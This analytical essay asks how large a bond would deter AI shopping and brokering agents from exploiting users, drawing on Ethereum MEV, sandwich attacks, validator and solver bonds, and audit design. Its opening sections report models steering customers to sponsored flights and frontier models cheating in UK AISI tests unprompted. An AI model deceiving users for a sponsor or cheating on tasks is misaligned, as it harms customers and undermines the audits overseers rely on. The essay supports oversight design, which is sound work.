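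An agent's lack of desire for money is limited reassurance, because a sandwich bot doesn't want money either, and its owner wrote it to make as much as possible. An operator could similarly train a shopping agent on revenue, and the agent would learn to do whatever raised its score, even if nobody had asked it to mislead customers. Good instructions may not undo such habits. When the researchers told models to consider only the customer's interests, most improved, but GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

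Models also break rules when no money is at stake. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated in security tests by the UK AI Security Institute, though nobody had prompted them to. When asked afterwards, they called the cheating wrong less than half the time. The models were trying to complete a task, and a shopping agent whose task is to increase sales could cut corners for the same reason.

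How often an agent works against its user also depends heavily on the model. If the flight-booking results in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* applied to the shopping example, and every customer who received a sponsored recommendation paid an extra $5, customers would lose a total of $14,000 a day with Claude 4.5 Opus and $41,500 a day with Grok 4.1 Fast.

The rates probably wouldn't carry over exactly, since a model may be more willing to recommend a product that costs 5% more than a flight at nearly twice the price. But a threefold difference makes it hard to generalise about the risk from AI agents. The developer's name isn't a reliable guide either. When the models answered without reasoning first, Claude Sonnet 4 described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one in 82% to 93% of the cases where it mentioned the sponsored flight, compared with 2% to 4% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

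The harm from cheating can also grow while the rate stays low. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheat no more often, because their methods may work better and be harder to detect. The expected loss is the rate of cheating times the average gain, and the bZx attacks and the copying bots showed how much that gain can grow with skill.

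### How good a guide is extractable value?

The comparison works best for identifying which roles are risky. On Ethereum, the value comes from the gap between what people would accept and what they should have received, and it goes to whoever can see that gap and act on it first. A broker that knows a user's limit and controls the shortlist is in the same position. Sandwich attackers, restrained by almost nothing but cost, took 63% of the best possible profit in Qin and colleagues' comparison. The same share of the shopping example would be $31,500 a day.

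An agent would usually find it harder to take that much. A sandwich bot needs nobody's cooperation, finishes within one block and can often arrange for its trades to fail together if something goes wrong. A shopping agent acting on its own would have to find a seller, agree on a secret payment and trust the seller to make it. The seller might refuse or report the offer, and the payments might take weeks to arrive. The agent would also need to hide what it was doing, which blockchain attackers don't, because its users would soon leave if they found out it was taking 63% of what they would tolerate.

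This objection is much weaker when the operator extracts the value. A booking company can sign an ordinary commission contract, receive the money openly and instruct its agent to favour the sponsor. The company takes no market risk, and the customer may never see the contract. Stockbrokers are a better comparison here than sandwich bots. They too had a continuing relationship with their clients, and Robinhood's customers lost money through worse prices that few of them could have detected.

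Competition may also be weaker for AI brokers. Searchers who find the same sandwich attack bid away nearly all of their profit, but only one agent may know a particular user's budget. Its operator would then resemble the bots that found private orders in discarded blocks, which had few rivals and paid away only 11% of their gross profit. So an agent might extract less in total than an Ethereum bot and still keep a larger share of it.

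Only some AI agents face a similar heavy tail. An agent that makes ten thousand purchases of $100 each has a fairly steady flow of chances to cheat, none of which could gain it more than a few dollars. An agent that negotiates company takeovers or buys a factory's supplies would occasionally handle a deal worth more than all its others together. Its good record on small deals would be weak evidence of how it would behave on the large one.

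Extractable value is therefore a reasonable guide to what an agent's position could be worth, but it doesn't reliably predict how much a given agent will take, which depends on the model, its instructions and who can check its records. No public ledger shows that amount, but an auditor could adapt the method that Schwarz and colleagues used on stockbrokers. The auditor could send identical requests through several agents at the same moment, change only what each agent learns about the buyer's budget, and compare the prices.

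## Can a bond be sized from figures like these?

A bond is a deposit that an agent loses if it breaks its promise to act honestly. An agent that cares only about money has no reason to cheat as long as

G ≤ q(B + V)

where G is the gain from cheating, q is the chance that someone catches and punishes the agent, B is the bond and V is the value today of the future income it would lose. The formula assumes that the agent keeps G even if it gets caught.

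Suppose the operator of the shopping agent in the earlier example takes $25,000 a day, half of what its users would tolerate, and nobody checks its records for 30 days. G is then $750,000. If the operator has a 50% chance of being caught and would then lose $400,000 in future profit, the bond must be at least 750,000 / 0.5 − 400,000 = $1.1 million. If the chance is 10%, the bond must be at least $7.1 million.

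The chance of getting caught depends on the offence. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, assumes that an automatic comparison of files will almost always catch an agent that delivers a different output from the one it promised, but will almost never catch an answer in the right format with the wrong meaning. Having several agents repeat the task raises the chance of catching a wrong answer of this kind to between 33% and 67%, and human review raises it to between 70% and 90%. These look like design estimates rather than measurements, but the near-zero figures matter most, because no bond is large enough to deter an offence when q, the chance of catching it, is close to zero.

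On a blockchain, code can confiscate a bond automatically, so nobody has to decide whether punishing the offender is worth the trouble. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) treats this as the main advantage over ordinary contracts. But code can punish only offences it can detect, such as signing two blocks for the same turn. *Mempool Privacy* (2023) points out that a validator can extract value through a second account that has nothing at stake.

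### The best day, not the average day

An agent that can wait will cheat when the gain is largest, so a bond based on the average gain is too small. *MEV-ACE* (2026), a proposal for ordering transactions more fairly, instead requires the penalty to exceed the most a block producer could gain from any single block.

Ethereum produces about 7,200 blocks a day, so a bond that covers the payment in 99.9% of blocks is too small about seven times a day. In the week sampled in January 2026, that bond would have been 5.72 ETH, nearly 100 times the average payment. The builder Titan, which had a 47.6% share of blocks, would see a larger payment three or four times a day. A validator that proposes 3.2 blocks a year would see one about once every 300 years.

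The right percentile therefore depends on how many chances an agent gets. If an agent gets n chances, its bond must cover all but a fraction 0.01/n of them to keep the risk that any one exceeds the bond to 1%. A validator that stays for five years proposes about 16 blocks, so its bond must cover 99.94% of blocks. If payments above 5.72 ETH follow a power law with an exponent of 1.3, that requires a bond of about 8 ETH. Titan builds about 1.25 million blocks a year, and the same calculation gives a bond of 48,000 ETH for one year, or $84 million at November 2026 prices.

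The second figure is a guess, because it is far larger than any payment in the sample. Both figures also treat the whole payment as the gain from cheating. But the contrast would remain with better data. The same payments can justify a modest bond for a validator and an impossibly large one for a builder.

Smith (2022), in *A Risk Analysis of Rocket Pool Low Ether Bonded (LEB) Minipools*, did a similar calculation for the staking service Rocket Pool, which lets people run validators with only part of the required 32 ETH. Depositors supply the rest. The operators are supposed to share the payments from their blocks, but they control the address that receives the money and can keep it all. Smith took the payments from 432,000 blocks in spring 2022 and simulated 100,000 validators that drew blocks at random from this set.

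| Share of validators | Largest payment in one year (ETH) | Largest payment in three years (ETH) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% met nothing above | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 95% met nothing above | 1.57 | 4.42 |
| 99% met nothing above | 7.22 | 28.3 |
| 99.9% met nothing above | 80.7 | 153 |

Smith recommended a bond of 4 ETH, plus 1.6 ETH worth of Rocket Pool's own token. The 4 ETH is well above the 95% level for one year but slightly below it for three years.

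On a larger network that Smith also considered, an operator with one validator would wait 83 years on average for a block worth more than 4 ETH, but a pool of 1,000 validators would receive about one a month. Raising the bond helps little, because blocks worth more than 8 ETH contained 32% of all the money in the sample, and blocks worth more than 16 ETH still contained 28%.

Researchers at Lido, a larger staking service, reached a similar conclusion. *Risk assessment for community staking* found that 4 ETH would cover the worst slashing and neglect they considered realistic, but that no reasonable bond would cover the theft of extremely valuable blocks. *Non-linear bond as sybil attack resistance mechanism* simulated an operator with ten validators that stole any payment larger than its 4 ETH bond, gave up the bond and immediately rejoined. No such payment arrived in 94% of the simulated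 years, but the strategy still raised the operator's expected income by about 17%.

Putting all ten bonds at risk for any one theft would be a stronger deterrent. But the operator could avoid this by registering each validator under a different name. According to the note, Lido would have to cut the bond from 4 ETH to 2.8 ETH per validator to make honest registration equally profitable.

### A better reputation means more to steal

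According to the condition at the start, an agent with a valuable reputation needs a smaller bond, because it has more income to lose. *AME* (2026), which proposes a way to pay contributors to generative AI, relies on this effect to reduce the deposits it requires. But a good reputation also brings in business, so the agent handles more of other people's money. In *Tempting the Agent* (2026), Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli work out which effect is stronger.

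In their model, an agent's business depends on its ratings and the length of its record. In each period it can work honestly for a fee or steal part of the money it handles. If it steals, it loses its stake, pays a cost to re-enter the market and starts again with almost no reputation. When reputations change very slowly and the agent would be honest after its restart, it steals if

θv − sv − r + W > (f − cs)v / (1 − δ)

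where v is the business it handles per period, θ is the share it can steal, s is the stake as a share of business, r is the cost of re-entry and W is the value of starting again. On the right, f is the fee, c is the cost per period of tying up a dollar of stake, and δ is the value today of a dollar received next period.

In their numerical examples, the agent can steal 70% of its business, and its fee is 6%. Suppose the most business it can attract is $1 million per period. Re-entry then costs $50,000, and a new identity starts with $10,000 of business. With δ at 0.9 and no stake, the choice looks like this:

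| Business per period | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing and starting again |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $180,000 | $165,400 |
| $446,000 | $267,600 | $267,600 |
| $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $655,400 |

The agent is honest until its business exceeds $446,000, and then it steals. A client who gave it more work because of its long, clean record would be giving it the reason to steal. If re-entry cost nothing, the agent would steal at any size.

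A stake of about 8% of the business it handles is enough to keep this agent honest at every size. Gatta and colleagues also give a simpler formula that ignores the future, which gives 61% with the same numbers. At their capital cost of 3% per period, the larger stake would use up 30% of the honest agent's fee, and the smaller one 4%.

The smaller figure depends heavily on δ, though. If δ is 0.95 instead of 0.9, future fees are worth twice as much today and the agent needs no stake. A regulator can't observe how patient an agent is, or whether its owner plans to close the business next month.

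Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically. When reputation changed slowly, the results closely matched the formula, and a large enough stake eliminated theft. When reputation responded faster to recent work, the formula fit less well, and a better reputation no longer always increased the temptation to steal. Theft was generally profitable in fewer situations when a cheat had to start again under a new identity than when it kept its old one with a lower rating.

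Staking has a cost even when it prevents theft. In the model, honest agents put less effort into their work as the required stake rises, because tying up capital makes extra business less profitable. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft, preferably in an asset that earns interest while it is locked up. Above some level, the stake would cost more than the fee, so honest work would lose money.

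The model's results probably understate the stake that a real agent would need. In the model, an agent loses its stake and its reputation whenever it steals, and the value of its business never jumps. A real agent may escape detection, or receive one order worth more than the rest of its work that year.

### Choosing a number

The simplest method is to take a high percentile of past gains and add a margin. Rocket Pool's *Bond curves* (2023) adds the margin by assuming a market three times as lucrative as the historical one, in which every operator steals whenever it can and is as skilled as a professional builder. Under those assumptions, a penalty of 4.5 ETH would limit the loss to about 10% of the value. The method works best for an agent that can only keep or pass on money that arrives anyway, and it fails when the agent can create the opportunity. A bond of twice the largest payment in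 the January 2026 sample would have covered about 1% of what the validator took from the sandwich bots in April 2023.

The size of a bond can also vary with market conditions. Arbitrage profits grow with the square of volatility, so a bond meant to cover them should quadruple when volatility doubles. But prices can jump within a second, before anyone can demand or deliver more collateral. Agents would also have to find the money when everyone else is short of it.

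Tying the bond to the value an agent handles avoids some of this delay, since a client can check the bond before handing over an order. *STAKESURE* (2024) applies a related idea to attacks that undo settled transactions, using validators' stakes to insure users against them. But the value of a broker's order does not limit what someone can earn from knowing about it. The investors who learned of Morgan Stanley's block trades made money by selling the same shares short elsewhere. An agent could do the same with borrowed money or derivatives and gain more than the order is worth.

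The market price of the position is attractive because it updates constantly and nobody has to guess how skilled the bidders are. Builders' payments on Ethereum and the Timeboost auctions on Arbitrum both provide such a price. But bidders pay for the profit they expect from ordinary use, which in April 2023 was far less than the validator took by cheating. The price can also fall when competition weakens, as may have happened on Arbitrum in 2026, even if the gain from cheating stays the same.

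The remaining option is to pay skilled searchers to take as much as they can from a copy of the system. Of these methods, only this one can find a strategy before somebody has used it. The replays described earlier show how much a better program can add. The result is still a lower bound, because the real agent may be more skilled than the testers. To catch something like the 2023 attack, the testers would also need permission to set bait, use several identities and trade on other markets.

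Some losses may be better insured than deterred. A post on Rocket Pool's forum, *Reimagining large block theft*, counted 815 payments above 8 ETH among 886,471 blocks. Ten blocks accounted for more than a third of what thieves could have taken from those large payments. The post proposed letting operators keep most of any such payment and charging every operator about 0.034 ETH per validator each year to compensate depositors. Another member objected that this would give up the bonds' ability to prevent most thefts in order to address the few they can't prevent.

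The proposal makes some sense for a pool of thousands of validators, where the total loss is fairly predictable. It would not work for a market with two dominant builders, because there would be nobody to share the loss with.

### Bonds that honest agents can't afford

A bond large enough to cover the worst case may exclude the small, honest agents that keep a market competitive. CoW Protocol, the batch auction on Ethereum, requires a bond from the solvers who fill its orders. According to CoW DAO's *Bonding pools*, a full bond is $500,000 in dollar-pegged tokens plus 1.5 million COW tokens.

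harisang and notsoformal (2026), in *Simplifying the operations of the CoW DAO bonding pool*, proposed setting aside 20% of each solver's rewards towards a bond. One team of solvers replied that a full bond now costs about $750,000 and that even a leading solver would need about 16 years to save that much. This implies rewards of roughly $234,000 a year, so the bond equals more than three years of a leading solver's entire income.

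An honest solver gets the bond back, so posting it costs the solver the return the money could have earned elsewhere. At 5%, that would be $37,500 a year on a $750,000 bond. But the solver has to own or borrow the $750,000 first, which is easy for a large trading firm and perhaps impossible for a new team.

Most solvers have therefore shared a bond. In May 2024, one pool funded by CoW DAO covered 14 of the 20 solvers. Sharing lets small teams take part, but a large theft by one solver could use up the pool and stop the others from working until someone refilled it.

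The usual reply to this objection is that a bond only has to cover losses that other safeguards don't prevent. In *CIP-44*, fleupold (2024) applied this reasoning to CoW's solvers. A solver could lose money held in the protocol's own contract, but the protocol could limit that loss by withdrawing the money often. A solver could also fill orders it had not won, at the worst price each user would accept, and fleupold acknowledged that this damage had no strict upper limit. The proposal therefore required a digital signature from CoW's auction software to prove that the solver had won. With both safeguards, fleupold argued, a bond of $100,000 plus 1 million COW would be enough.

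One known loss fits within that amount. *Slashing of the GlueX Protocol solver and the CoW DAO bonding pool* (Chris and Angelidakis, 2024) puts it at $76,783, all from the protocol's contract. But frequent withdrawals limit losses of this kind, so it is weak evidence about losses without such a limit. Two years after fleupold's proposal, harisang and notsoformal wrote that nobody had built the signature check. They suggested dropping the check and setting the smaller bond at $200,000, or at $100,000 plus 500,000 COW. The argument for a smaller bond is sound only if the safeguards it relies on exist.

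Rocket Pool has also accepted smaller bonds, halving its requirement from 8 ETH to 4 ETH per validator in February 2026, according to The Defiant's *Why now is the best time to stake ETH on Rocket Pool*. Under Rocket Pool's *RPIP-42*, the penalty for stealing a payment is the stolen amount plus 0.2 ETH, and it can come from the bonds of all the operator's validators. Under these rules, Rocket Pool knowingly accepts a higher risk of theft from the smallest operators so that they can take part.

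Better-designed penalties can also spare honest agents. Alpturer and colleagues considered fining validators for skipped turns, to stop them from manipulating the draw that assigns blocks. Honest individuals miss about 1% to 2% of their turns by accident, so the proposed fine is small or zero for isolated misses early in an epoch. It rises steeply for several misses near the epoch's end, when skipping a turn helps a manipulator most.

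Sometimes a design change removes the need for a larger bond. D'Amato and Neuder credit two quick changes to the relay software with making the original April 2023 attack impossible, while a validator's deposit stayed at 32 ETH.

For the shopping agent, the equivalent would be to check its prices every day instead of every 30 days. The most it could take between checks would fall to $50,000, so the $400,000 in future profit would deter it without a bond, even if each check had only a 12.5% chance of catching it. The check would also work wherever the operator received its secret commissions, because the auditor would look at what users paid. But it relies on averaging thousands of similar purchases. If an agent negotiates one takeover a year, the auditor has nothing to average, so the client would need someone else to approve the deal before it closes.
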